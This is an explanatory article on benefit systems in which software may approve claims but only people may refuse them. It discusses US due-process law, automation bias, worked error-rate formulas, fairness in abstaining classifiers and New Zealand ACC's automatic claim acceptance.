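# Approving benefit claims automatically while sending denials to a person

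## What the rule is and why people argue about it

One-sided automation lets software approve a claim but allows only a person to refuse it. Public agencies and insurers use versions of it for accident compensation, visa applications, unemployment benefit and medical treatment. They often receive more claims than their staff can read, and many of the claims are simple, so software can clear those while staff work on the rest. Supporters of the rule want people to handle refusals because they think a mistaken refusal usually hurts a claimant more than a mistaken approval hurts anyone. People disagree about whether that is true often enough to justify the rule, and about whether the person reviewing the claim really decides anything.

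The question has become pressing in the United States. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that states are handing time-consuming eligibility work to AI. In 2027, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and SNAP (federal food assistance) will adopt stricter work requirements and check eligibility more often.

### One claim, two routes

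Suppose a warehouse worker named Dora Pell loses her job and applies for unemployment insurance, which US states pay to people who lose work through no fault of their own. The state needs to know whether she earned enough beforehand and why she left. Software looks up her wages and compares her account of how the job ended with her employer's. Both say the warehouse closed her shift, and her earnings are above the threshold. The software therefore approves the claim, and the state pays her without anyone reviewing it, which is called an automatic approval.

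Suppose instead that the employer reports that Dora resigned, and she writes that she left to look after her father, who had a stroke. The software cannot reconcile the two accounts, so it passes the file to an adjudicator, the official who decides disputed claims, without approving it. Dora's claim is now a referred claim, and nobody has refused it. The adjudicator rings her, asks for a letter from the hospital and makes a decision. If the decision is a refusal, the adjudicator writes down the reasons and Dora can appeal.

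Under this rule, software can wrongly approve a claim on its own. For example, it might pay Dora based on a false statement that her employer didn't contradict. It can't wrongly deny a claim on its own, but it can influence the person who does. An adjudicator who knows that the software approves most claims may take a referral as a sign against the claim, even if it came with no recommendation.

### Three arrangements that look alike

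Officials can truthfully describe quite different systems as having a human in the loop. Wisconsin's unemployment agency ran a system that fits the definition of one-sided automation fairly well. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law article on AI in US benefit offices, describes how the state trained a model with Google during the pandemic to process claims with a "hold". A hold is a flag that stops payment until someone settles a question about eligibility. The model either removed the hold, which released the money, or left it for staff. Officials stressed that they denied no benefits on the basis of the tool.

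Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, by contrast, can fairly be called "recommended refusal". The software analyses hearing transcripts and evidence and recommends a decision, which may go against the claimant, and a human referee reviews it. The tool reportedly cuts the work from several hours to five minutes, but that speed is also a reason for worry. Ho and colleagues quote a former deputy director at the US Department of Labor who found it "a little bit concerning" if staff under pressure to clear a backlog only had to tick a box. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests even when it is wrong, can lead referees to sign off on recommendations without properly checking them.

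Under two-sided automation, software both approves and denies claims, and a person reviews a decision only if the claimant objects. Michigan's fraud detection system came close to this between 2013 and 2015. The state used it to accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, most of them with no human review before the finding took effect, and a later analysis put the system's error rate at 93 percent.

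If the person does nothing, a claim the machine hasn't approved stays open under one-sided automation and recommended refusal, but is already refused under two-sided automation. Recommended refusal differs from one-sided automation because the person can refuse the claim with one click by accepting the machine's recommendation. Real systems can fall between these arrangements. Wisconsin's model produced a "confidence score" for each claim, and an agency that shows adjudicators a low score comes closer to recommending a refusal, whatever its written policy.

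### What counts as an adverse decision

The rule protects people only from the decisions it covers, so "adverse decision" needs to include any refusal, reduction, partial award, suspension or termination of a benefit. A rule that only banned software from "denying claims" would leave out many of these decisions.

A ban on automatic denials does not cover software that approves a claim but reduces the benefit. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued over it, told Axios that the system cut the hours of thousands of people. A ban on automatic denials would not have applied, because someone whose hours fall by half still has an approved claim. Similarly, if Dora claims twenty-six weeks of benefit and the software grants twelve, the agency's statistics will show an approval. A rule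 would cover both cases if it allowed software only to approve claims in full and required it to refer all others to a person.

Delay is harder to classify because it is not a decision, though it can have the same effect as one. In Missouri, food assistance applicants had to complete an interview, but the agency was so short of staff that many could not get one. It then denied them for failing to interview. According to the court ruling that Ho and colleagues cite, one centre for applicants had a queue out of the door and a wait of more than two hours. No algorithm was involved, so an agency that keeps machines out of denials entirely can still turn eligible people away through its procedures.

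Requests for documents raise the same problem in a milder form. Software can save everyone time by noticing a blank answer and sending a follow-up question. But if it asks Dora for the same payslip three times and closes her file when she misses the third letter, it has refused her claim. A rule that addressed this would require a person to decide whether to close a file, limit how often the system may ask for documents, and set a deadline for deciding referred claims. It would also cover data mismatches. Axios notes that a slight difference in the income someone reports on two aid applications can remove them from programmes they qualify for.

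### The case for keeping refusals with people

The main argument is about how much harm is done by wrongly approving or wrongly denying a claim. Its best-known source in American law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which twenty recipients of public assistance challenged how New York ended aid. The city gave seven days' notice, a higher official reviewed the papers, and payments stopped. A recipient could have a full hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled that the Constitution's guarantee of due process, meaning fair procedure before government takes something from a person, required a hearing first. It reasoned that cutting off aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". A recipient who wins an appeal receives back pay, but the money does not undo months without food or treatment.

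A person in that position is also poorly placed to appeal. The Supreme Court quoted an article which observed that appealing takes a security and tenacity that few dependent people have. New York's side argued that most recipients accepted termination without challenge, so holding hearings only afterwards would save money by reducing their number. For software design, the same fact supports reviewing denials before they take effect, because if few people appeal, an agency that relies on appeals to find its wrongful denials will miss most of them. However, the opinion gives no figure and is more than fifty years old, so the claim should be checked before it is applied to a present-day programme.

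Claimants rarely need to know why they were approved, but they need to know why they were refused so that they can correct mistakes or contest the decision. *Goldberg* required notice with detailed reasons, a chance to answer them in person before an impartial decision-maker, and a decision that stated its grounds and the evidence behind them. A score that a model derives from past claims is not a reason in this sense. An agency might build software that produces proper reasons, at least for a simple rule such as an earnings threshold, so this part of the argument is weaker when the refusal depends on arithmetic.

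### The case against

Wrongful grants cost money that is hard to get back. The majority in *Goldberg* conceded that New York probably could not recover what it paid to ineligible people while they waited for hearings. Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the ruling forced government to go on paying money "that it does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". Automatic approval adds a risk he did not have to consider, which is that anyone who learns which answers the software accepts can submit them repeatedly. Ho and colleagues cite an official estimate that about 11 percent of US unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, some $100 billion, went to fraud. That sum gives an idea of what fast payment can cost, though automatic approval cannot explain all of it, since claims rose to as much as thirty-three times their normal volume and overwhelmed every kind of check.

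A wrongful grant can also hurt the recipient. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, that the Social Security Administration may recover overpayments by cutting later benefits or asking for a refund. The law makes an exception for people who were not at fault, if recovery would be unjust or defeat the programme's purpose, but not everyone will qualify. Dora, wrongly approved in March, could spend the money on rent and owe it back to the state by autumn.

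Another objection is that claimants whom the software does not approve have to wait, and they disproportionately have complicated lives, with problems such as irregular earnings, a disputed resignation or a sick parent. The queue shortens if the agency moves the staff it frees up to referred claims, but referred claimants may be worse off than before if it cuts those posts. Delays can be severe even without automation. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, point out that the share of unemployment claims paid on time fell from 97 percent before the pandemic to under 60 percent during it.

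Finally, human review may be nominal, meaning that a person signs off without really examining the claim. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from US health insurers. People also make many mistakes when they do examine a claim. Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 involved either a wrong decision by a human or improper notice. That figure combines two faults, and an applicant who received a badly worded letter may still have been ineligible. Even so, it makes it hard to believe that a denial is safe because a person made it. This is a reason to demand better human decisions, but letting software deny claims instead would require evidence that it does so more accurately.

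### The balancing test

US courts weigh considerations like these under a test from *Mathews*. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. It gave him its reasons and a chance to reply in writing, and then his benefits ended. He argued that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to two, and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due:

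- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive the person of that interest, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce the risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

On the private interest, the Court reasoned that a disabled worker would probably be in less desperate need than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. It admitted that this difference "can be overstated", since someone too disabled to work can hardly take a temporary job, and a hearing decision came more than a year after payments stopped. It thought the risk of error in deciding on paper was lower in disability cases, which rely on doctors' reports, than in welfare cases, which often involve disputed facts and questions of honesty. It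 also concluded that giving everyone a hearing on demand would cost too much for what it added.

Both cases concerned people who stood to lose a benefit they already had, and neither involved software, so they do not establish that a human must sign every refusal. But the *Mathews* test is relevant to one-sided automation because its second factor covers only wrongful deprivations, while wrongful grants fall under the third factor, as a cost to the government. A lawyer who starts from *Mathews* will therefore look for stronger safeguards on refusals than on approvals, especially where the claimant is poor and the facts are in dispute.

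The test also requires numbers that agencies often lack. Ho and colleagues argue that a court or agency cannot weigh the risk of a wrongful deprivation if nobody has measured the system's error rate, and that using AI in benefit decisions without evaluating it therefore probably breaches due process. Courts have not yet adopted this as a general rule. The rule is useful in practice because it also applies to human reviewers, so an agency would have to find out whether they or the AI system make more mistakes.

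### Safeguards that grow with autonomy

Martin and colleagues argue more broadly from *Mathews* that procedure should match risk, so the government should not apply a single set of safeguards to all its AI. They criticise a 2023 draft memo from the White House budget office that would have required impact assessments, public consultation, human consideration and a right to opt out for any AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" decisions about benefits. They object that this phrase could cover almost anything. The uses of AI they describe in an unemployment office range from software that turns scanned forms into text to "auto-adjudication", where no human reviews the outcome. Between these are tools that summarise documents or check draft decisions for errors, followed by tools that flag claims for investigation or draft a preliminary decision.

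Their example of the harm is the right to opt out. If checking a form for blank answers counts as AI review, and many people decline it, the office has to run a manual process alongside the automated one. Everyone then waits longer, including those who opted out. Such safeguards protect claimants only if the manual process is good, and they think it is often slow and wrong. They propose that scrutiny should rise with a system's autonomy, and that agencies should regularly have people check a random sample of AI outputs. The final memo of March 2024 narrowed the definition and moderated the requirements, but kept the single threshold they had criticised.

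The argument is persuasive for scanned forms but fits one-sided automation less well, because Martin and colleagues treat systems that grant benefits on their own and systems that deny them on their own as equally autonomous. On their scale, Wisconsin's model belongs near the most autonomous end, although it refused nobody. Nevada's is slightly less autonomous because a referee signs each decision, but a hurried referee could let it deny many people. Martin and colleagues recognize part of this problem and warn agencies to test the software and staff together to guard against automation bias. A sensible scheme would probably consider both how independently the software acts and whether its output can go against the claimant.

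Taking autonomy seriously means checking approvals as well, which supporters of one-sided automation can easily overlook. Wisconsin's state auditors projected that the model's weekly error rate ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 percent over its six months of use. Ho and colleagues caution that it is unclear how to compare this with the federal quality measure for unemployment decisions, which showed 29 to 33 percent but also counts faults such as a poor explanation. The agency relied on tests it had run while designing the model. When the auditors told it to keep testing, it declined, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model, which it considered necessary only after a significant change in law or policy.

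## A worked example with 10,000 claims

The effect of one-sided automation depends on how many claims the software approves, how many of those approvals are wrong, and how often human reviewers make mistakes on the rest. In this example, an agency receives 10,000 claims, 7,000 from people entitled to the benefit and 3,000 from people who are not. These numbers are invented, and readers can replace them with a real agency's.

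### Four ways to decide the same claims

Suppose staff decide every claim and get 10 percent wrong in each direction. They refuse 700 eligible people and pay 300 ineligible ones.

The agency then installs software that approves 80 percent of the eligible claimants and 5 percent of the ineligible ones. That produces 5,600 correct approvals and 150 wrongful grants. The remaining 4,250 claims go to staff, who still wrongly decide 10 percent of each group. They refuse 140 of the 1,400 eligible people in the queue and pay 285 of the 2,850 ineligible ones. Wrongful denials have fallen from 700 to 140, and wrongful grants have risen from 300 to 435.

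If the software instead refuses every claim it does not approve, it makes 1,400 wrongful denials and 150 wrongful grants. Having a person sign the refusals changes little if that person barely reviews them. A reviewer who reverses 5 percent of the refusals at random leaves 1,330 wrongful denials and approves about 143 more ineligible people.

| Arrangement | Claims sent to a person | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants |
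|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 10,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Software approves, people examine the rest | 4,250 | 140 | 435 |
| Software approves and refuses | 0 | 1,400 | 150 |
| Software approves, a person reverses 5 percent of the rest at random | 4,250 | 1,330 | 293 |

The second and fourth rows could describe two agencies with the same written policy, because a person signs every refusal in both. But one agency wrongly refuses more than nine times as many people as the other.

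Two formulas give these results for any set of rates. Let *a* be the share of eligible people whom the software approves and *b* the share of ineligible people whom it approves. Let *d* be the share of eligible people in the queue whom reviewers refuse, and *g* the share of ineligible people in the queue whom they pay. Then:

wrongful denials per eligible person = (1 − a)d

wrongful grants per ineligible person = b + (1 − b)g

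An eligible person is wrongly denied only if the software doesn't approve the claim and the reviewer then denies it, so the two error rates multiply, whereas an ineligible person is paid if either one approves the claim. If reviewers' error rates stay the same, one-sided automation always reduces wrongful denials and, unless the software never approves an ineligible person, increases wrongful grants. In the example, the agency avoids 560 wrongful denials and makes 135 more wrongful grants. Even without counting the staff time saved, that is a good exchange unless the agency thinks a wrongful grant is more than four times as bad as a wrongful denial.

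The share of refusals that are wrong is different from *d*. When staff decide every claim, they issue 3,400 refusals, and 700 of those, or 21 percent, are wrong, even though *d* is 10 percent. The finding that nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 were faulty is a share of refusals, so it can't be used as *d* in the formula.

The agency also saves less work than the 57.5 percent drop in claims read by staff suggests, because the software approves the claims that are quickest to review. In a breast-screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. If benefit claims followed the same ratio, the agency would save about 44 percent of its reviewing time.

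### How much worse reviewers can get

All of this assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rate as before. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* likewise assumes that radiologists' behaviour would not change when it estimates how well they would do on the scans left after software set aside those with the lowest scores. It estimates that radiologists could skip 47 percent of scans this way, but that 7 percent of cancers would go unread.

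In the benefits example, wrongful denials return to 700 once *d* reaches 50 percent, because reviewers then refuse half of the 1,400 eligible people in the queue. The break-even value of *d* is the old error rate divided by (1 − *a*). If the software approved only half of the eligible people, the gain would disappear once *d* reached 20 percent.

One reason to expect a higher *d* is that referred claims are harder, as Dora Pell's was when her employer contradicted her. Adjudicators presumably also made more mistakes over conflicting accounts before the software arrived. Suppose they had always refused 5 percent of the eligible people with easy claims and 30 percent of those with hard ones. That makes 280 and 420 wrongful denials, the same total of 700. When the software approves the easy claims, 420 remain. The measured *d* is now 30 percent, although reviewers make mistakes on hard claims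 at the same rate as before, and the agency has avoided 280 wrongful denials instead of 560.

Automatic approval can prevent a wrongful denial only if the claim is simple enough for the software to approve. If all 700 wrongful denials were on hard claims, it would prevent none of them. Before buying the software, an agency should therefore find out how often its staff wrongly deny simple claims.

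A change in how reviewers judge claims can push wrongful denials above the old level, but harder claims alone cannot. Before automation, 70 percent of the claims reviewers saw came from eligible people, compared with 33 percent of the claims now referred to them. Reviewers used to refuse about a third of claims and now refuse nearly two thirds, which may lead them to expect the next claim to be ineligible too.

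### Experiments on how often people see what they are looking for

Psychologists have studied this mostly in people who search images for something rare, such as a tumour or a weapon. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart, from criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before saying they have found something.

The closest experiment to a queue that software has already sorted comes from breast screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish hospital, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists who first read these images did so during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. They recalled 61 percent of the women with cancer for further tests, and 2 percent of the healthy women.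 Three other radiologists then read the same images as one set, without being told that half the women had cancer. They recalled 81 percent of the women with cancer and 33 percent of the healthy women.

Recalling a woman is like refusing a claim, and a healthy woman is like an eligible claimant, so the equivalent of *d* rose from 2 to 33 percent. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and subconsciously lowered their threshold for recalling someone. They expect the same to happen when software sends radiologists only the high-risk scans. However, the two percentages come from different radiologists, and those in the study had no earlier scans or patient histories to consult and knew that no real patient would be recalled. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

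In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) describe slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine workload of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1 percent of the scans the practice read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session and missed 12 percent of the cancers, whereas the practice had missed 30 percent of the same cancers in its routine work. False alarms were more common in the laboratory, at 27 percent compared with 20 percent, but that difference could be due to chance. For benefits the false alarms matter most, so the study supports the worry about reviewers less strongly than the difference in missed cancers suggests.

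A larger body of work supports this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's searches for a target when it appeared in 1 to 30 percent of cases and when it appeared in 40 to 60 percent. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence to report one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished. Most of the rare targets appeared only 2 to 5 percent of the time, whereas the share of ineligible claims in the benefits example rises from 30 to 67 percent, a range these experiments barely cover.

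How often targets appear can have a large effect on misses but only a slight effect on false alarms. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 40 percent of targets when targets appeared a tenth of the time and 58 percent when they appeared half the time, but their false alarm rate rose only from 0.4 to 2 percent.

A rough calculation shows how much a shift in the reviewer's criterion could matter to claimants. In the standard model, the evidence for eligible and ineligible claims follows two overlapping bell curves, and the criterion is the point above which the reviewer approves a claim. Suppose a reviewer who wrongly denied 10 percent of eligible claimants and wrongly approved 10 percent of ineligible ones raises the criterion just enough to account for the new mix of claims, but still tells eligible from ineligible claims equally well.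 The reviewer would then deny 25 percent of eligible people in the queue and approve 3 percent of ineligible ones, which comes to about 350 wrongful denials and 234 wrongful grants. Some adjustment of this kind is reasonable because the queue contains a higher share of ineligible people, but it means denying more eligible people whose files are unclear.

Other experiments have found the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. When that share fell to about 4 percent for half of the students, those students began to reject ambiguous proposals more often. The effect also ran in reverse in a simpler task, where people became less likely to call a purplish dot blue when blue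 dots became more common. Benefit reviewers who behaved like this would become more lenient in a queue full of ineligible claims, which would lower *d* and raise *g*.

The direction of the shift seems to depend on whether people learn straight away if each answer was right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards missing rare targets was stronger with this feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, it appeared only with feedback, and without it there was a slight, statistically insignificant shift the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) tested experts and novices on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. With feedback, both groups reported fewer cancerous cells when these were rare, but neither shifted significantly without it.

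Benefit reviewers rarely get such feedback. They may hear about an appeal months later, but only on claims they refused. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), which tested security professionals on spotting fake IDs, points out that real screeners cannot get feedback after every decision, because nobody would need a screener if the right answer were known. So it is uncertain whether a queue of referred claims makes reviewers harsher, though they may still take the referral itself as a bad sign.

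Seeing the software's opinion also influences reviewers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their radiologists read the images again six weeks later, this time with scores from an AI system set up for ordinary screening. With the scores, the radiologists wrongly recalled only 14 percent of the healthy women, but the share of cancers they caught fell from 81 to 75 percent. Both rates moved closer to the system's own. An agency that wants independent decisions should therefore hide the software's score from its reviewers.

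### A group that loses while the total improves

Suppose the 7,000 eligible people belong to two groups. Group A has 6,000 people with a single steady employer. Group B has 1,000 people who have held several short jobs, and their wage records often don't match. The software approves 85 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, which still comes to 80 percent overall.

When staff decided everything, they wrongly refused 600 people in group A and 100 in group B. The software now refers 900 eligible people from group A and 500 from group B to reviewers. If the reviewers refuse 30 percent of them (*d* = 30 percent), wrongful denials fall from 600 to 270 in group A but rise from 100 to 150 in group B, and the total falls from 700 to 420. Group B is worse off than before whenever *d* is above 20 percent, while the total is lower than before as long as *d* is below 50 percent. Between those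 two rates, an agency could truthfully report fewer wrongful denials overall while wrongly refusing more people in group B.

The effect on group B depends on why *d* is 30 percent. The example assumes that reviewers treated both groups alike before the software was introduced and became harsher afterwards. If they have instead always refused 5 percent of easy claims and 30 percent of hard ones, then group B had 175 wrongful denials before and has 150 now. Nobody is worse off in that case, although wrongful denials fall by almost half in group A and by only a seventh in group B. An agency can tell which has happened only if it measures wrongful denials in each group before it turns the software on. In either case, group B waits longer, because half of its eligible members go into the queue, compared with 15 percent of group A's.

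Computer scientists call this selective classification. A model makes a prediction only when it is confident enough, and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes how designers accept lower coverage to reduce errors on the cases the model does decide. The software in the example has a coverage of 57.5 percent, and 2.6 percent of its approvals are wrong.

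An early paper, *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), showed that abstaining can help some groups far more than others. The researchers trained models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each of which contained a misleading clue. One task was to spot fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and then miss the fluid in patients without one. These patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

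Each model abstained on the cases where it was least confident. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on that group rose from 65 to 75 percent when the model decided only half of all cases, while accuracy on the next-lowest group rose from 77 to 95 percent. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group fell, because the model was most confident about that group when it was wrong. The other three datasets gave mixed results.

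Jones and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If a model's confidence in its right and wrong answers for a group follows a symmetric, roughly bell-shaped pattern, abstaining improves accuracy for that group when the model starts out right more than half the time, and reduces it when the model starts out below half. They had some success with a training method that focuses on whichever group the model handles worst. Abstaining then helped every group, but to use this method the agency would need to know which group each person in the training data belongs to.

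The models Jones and colleagues studied could give either answer or abstain, whereas one-sided software can only approve or refer. If the software is confidently wrong about an eligible person, the claim goes to a reviewer, which is better than an immediate refusal. But that person still has to wait and may get a harsh reviewer. Jones and colleagues did not examine the downsides of abstaining, or whether it is fair to abstain more often for one group than another, and those questions matter more for benefits.

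*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups, so abstaining can widen existing gaps. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), however, cites research in which abstaining makes a system fairer. Schreuder and Chzhen showed in 2021 that a model forced to decide every case cannot always meet certain standards of fairness, such as equal error rates across groups, and in 2024 Yin and colleagues designed algorithms that balance abstentions between groups. But the 2026 paper notes that such methods usually check only a few broad groups and can miss smaller ones within them. An agency could balance its referrals by accepting weaker evidence from group B, but it would then wrongly approve more claims. It would do better to obtain more complete wage records, so that the software can recognise more of group B's eligible claimants.

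### How sure the software should be

The agency also has to choose how likely a claimant must be to be eligible before the software approves the claim. Suppose the software estimates this probability, *p*, accurately, so that about 80 of every 100 claims scored at 0.8 come from eligible people. Let *D* be the loss from a wrongful denial, *G* the loss from a wrongful grant and *r* the loss from a review, including the claimant's wait.

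Approving the claim automatically costs (1 − p)G on average, since the claimant may be ineligible. Referring it always costs *r*. It also brings a risk that the reviewer will refuse an eligible person, which costs pdD on average, and a risk that they will pay an ineligible one, which costs (1 − p)gG. Automatic approval is therefore cheaper when:

(1 − p)G < r + pdD + (1 − p)gG

Subtracting (1 − p)gG from both sides gives (1 − p)G(1 − g) < r + pdD. Collecting the terms that contain *p* then gives the threshold:

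p > [G(1 − g) − r] / [G(1 − g) + dD]

Suppose a wrongful grant counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful denial as 3 and a review as 0.1, and that reviewers err 10 percent of the time in each direction. The threshold probability of eligibility for automatic approval is then 0.8 divided by 1.2, or 0.67. A claimant at the threshold has a one-in-three chance of being ineligible, but approving the claim has the same expected loss as sending it to a reviewer. More than half of the expected loss from review comes from the risk that the reviewer will refuse an eligible person.

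The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. It falls to 0.42 if a wrongful denial costs 10 instead of 3, rises to 0.75 if reviews cost nothing, and rises to 0.9 if reviewers never make mistakes. If *d* rises to 30 percent, the threshold drops to 0.44, so an agency with harsh reviewers should approve more claims automatically. Improving the reviews might be a better response, but the formula treats *d* as fixed. It also assumes that *p* stays accurate, which it will not if ineligible people learn which answers earn a high score.

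The same method can be used to ask when software should refuse a claim, and the answer is awkward for supporters of one-sided automation. An automatic refusal costs pD on average, which is less than the cost of a referral when:

p < (r + gG) / [D(1 − d) + gG]

With the original numbers, this threshold is 0.07, so on cost alone the software should refuse anyone with less than a 7 percent chance of being eligible. Raising the cost of a wrongful denial to 10 lowers the threshold to 2 percent but does not remove it. The calculation therefore does not justify a complete ban on automatic refusals, but other reasons might. One is that a claimant is owed an explanation and a chance to answer, whatever their score. Another is that the agency may not trust the software's lowest scores, since a person with missing records can look just like someone who is not eligible.

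Agencies may also find it hard to put numbers on *D* and *G*. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the right cost for abstaining is difficult to specify, and describes an alternative in which the designer fixes the coverage instead. An agency with enough staff to read 4,250 claims could have the software approve the 5,750 with the highest scores. This is easy to run, but the agency's risk then depends on how many staff it has. If the agency cut posts, the software would have to approve weaker claims to keep the queue the same length, even though nobody had decided that those claims were good enough.

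### Why approvals need a random check

The formulas are useful only to an agency that knows its error rates, and its ordinary records will not contain *b*. In the example, the software approved 5,750 people, of whom 150 were ineligible, but nobody knows this because nobody examined their claims.

This is a version of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Under one-sided automation, only the claims the software approves go unchecked.

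An agency may get a misleading estimate of the missing figure if it relies on the claims its staff examine. Ineligible people filed 67 percent of those referred claims, compared with 2.6 percent of the approved ones. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that a model's measured performance can be misleading when the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. If the software approves every claim of a certain kind, staff never examine one, so the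 sample has no claims of that kind to give more weight to.

The solution is to examine a random sample of the approved claims. If auditors check 400 of the 5,750, they should find about 10 wrongful grants, and could conclude that roughly 1 to 4 percent of approvals are wrong. They would need to check about four times as many claims to halve that margin. An agency may also want to check suspicious claims, which would uncover more wrongful grants per hour of work but would not show how common wrongful grants are.

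The auditors have to be much more accurate than ordinary reviewers. If they also misjudged 10 percent of eligible people and 10 percent of ineligible people, they would wrongly object to about 39 of the eligible people in the sample and catch 9 of the ineligible ones. The agency would conclude that 12 percent of its approvals were wrong, when the true figure is 2.6 percent. A sensible audit would therefore have a second person confirm each apparent mistake, and contact the claimant before anyone asks for money back.

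An agency could test its reviewers at the same time. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely mix scans with known answers into radiologists' work, as they did in their experiment. Similarly, the agency could add a random tenth of the claims the software would have approved to the review queue, unmarked. That would raise the share of eligible people in the queue from 33 to 41 percent, which might also make reviewers less likely to expect a bad claim. But reviewers with a *d* of 10 percent would wrongly refuse 56 of the eligible people added to the queue, so the agency should pay the added claims on time anyway and use the reviewers' decisions on them only as a test.

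The easy claims would not show how reviewers handle hard ones. To estimate *d* and *g* in the real queue, the agency would also need to re-examine a random sample of the referred claims that reviewers refused and another of those they granted, rather than rely on appeals.

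## New Zealand's accident compensation: accepting simple claims automatically

Since September 2018, New Zealand has accepted simple accident claims automatically nationwide, while leaving denials to a person. Its Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), a public body, pays for treatment, rehabilitation and lost earnings after an accident, whoever was at fault. Someone who sprains an ankle sees a doctor or physiotherapist, who sends ACC a form with the diagnosis and a short account of what happened. Under the *Accident Compensation Act 2001*, ACC must then decide whether the person has cover, meaning that the scheme accepts responsibility for the injury. It decides separately what the person receives, such as weekly payments for lost earnings.

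ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) describes the old process, in which about 69 staff received about 8,000 claims a day. A complete claim took about 30 seconds to process if the injury happened outside work and two and a half minutes if it happened at work. ACC accepted more than 96 percent of claims. Staff who spend 30 seconds on a form and nearly always accept it can't be examining it closely, so for simple claims the software replaced a review that was already close to nominal.

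### How the software decides a claim

Rules based on diagnosis codes and keywords send specialist claims, about 5 percent of the total, to dedicated teams. These claims include those for hearing loss and injuries caused by medical treatment, as well as "sensitive" claims, which mostly concern sexual violence.

For the remaining claims, a model estimates the probability that ACC would accept the claim. ACC built its models with the firm Nicholson Consulting, using 12 million anonymised claims from 2010 to 2016 (ACC, 2018). Staff had declined only about 4 percent of past claims, so the modellers raised that share to 15 percent in the data they used, to give the model enough declined claims to learn from. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the claim and converts the total into a probability. ACC considered neural networks, which tend to be slightly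 more accurate, but rejected them because their predictions are hard to explain.

The diagnosis affects the model's score more than all the other factors combined. The model also uses the person's age, where the accident happened, certain words on the form, how recently ACC declined a claim from the same person, and how often it has accepted claims from the same provider. A long gap between the accident and the claim lowers the score, although under the Act ACC cannot decline a claim just because it is late unless the delay makes the claim harder to decide.

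If a claim scores just below the threshold, a second model estimates its likely cost. The software accepts the cheap ones anyway, because investigating them would cost more than it would save. ACC therefore pays some doubtful claims on purpose, the same kind of trade-off involved in the approval threshold in the worked example.

A claim can list up to ten diagnoses, and if the software can't accept all of them, the whole claim goes to a person. ACC gives the example of someone with a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning. The software also refers any diagnosis with fewer than 30 past claims or fewer than 20 accepted ones. It can't decline a claim, and ACC decided that the staff who handle referred claims should not see its scores. That removes one source of automation bias, though staff still know that the software did not accept the claim.

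The provider's record of declined claims is the most questionable of these inputs. If ACC has often declined claims from a clinic, perhaps because the clinic fills in forms badly, a patient there with a straightforward injury is more likely to have to wait. Patients can see their own scores in their claim file, but the privacy assessment advised ACC to consider refusing requests for a provider's decline record, because releasing it could damage the provider's business.

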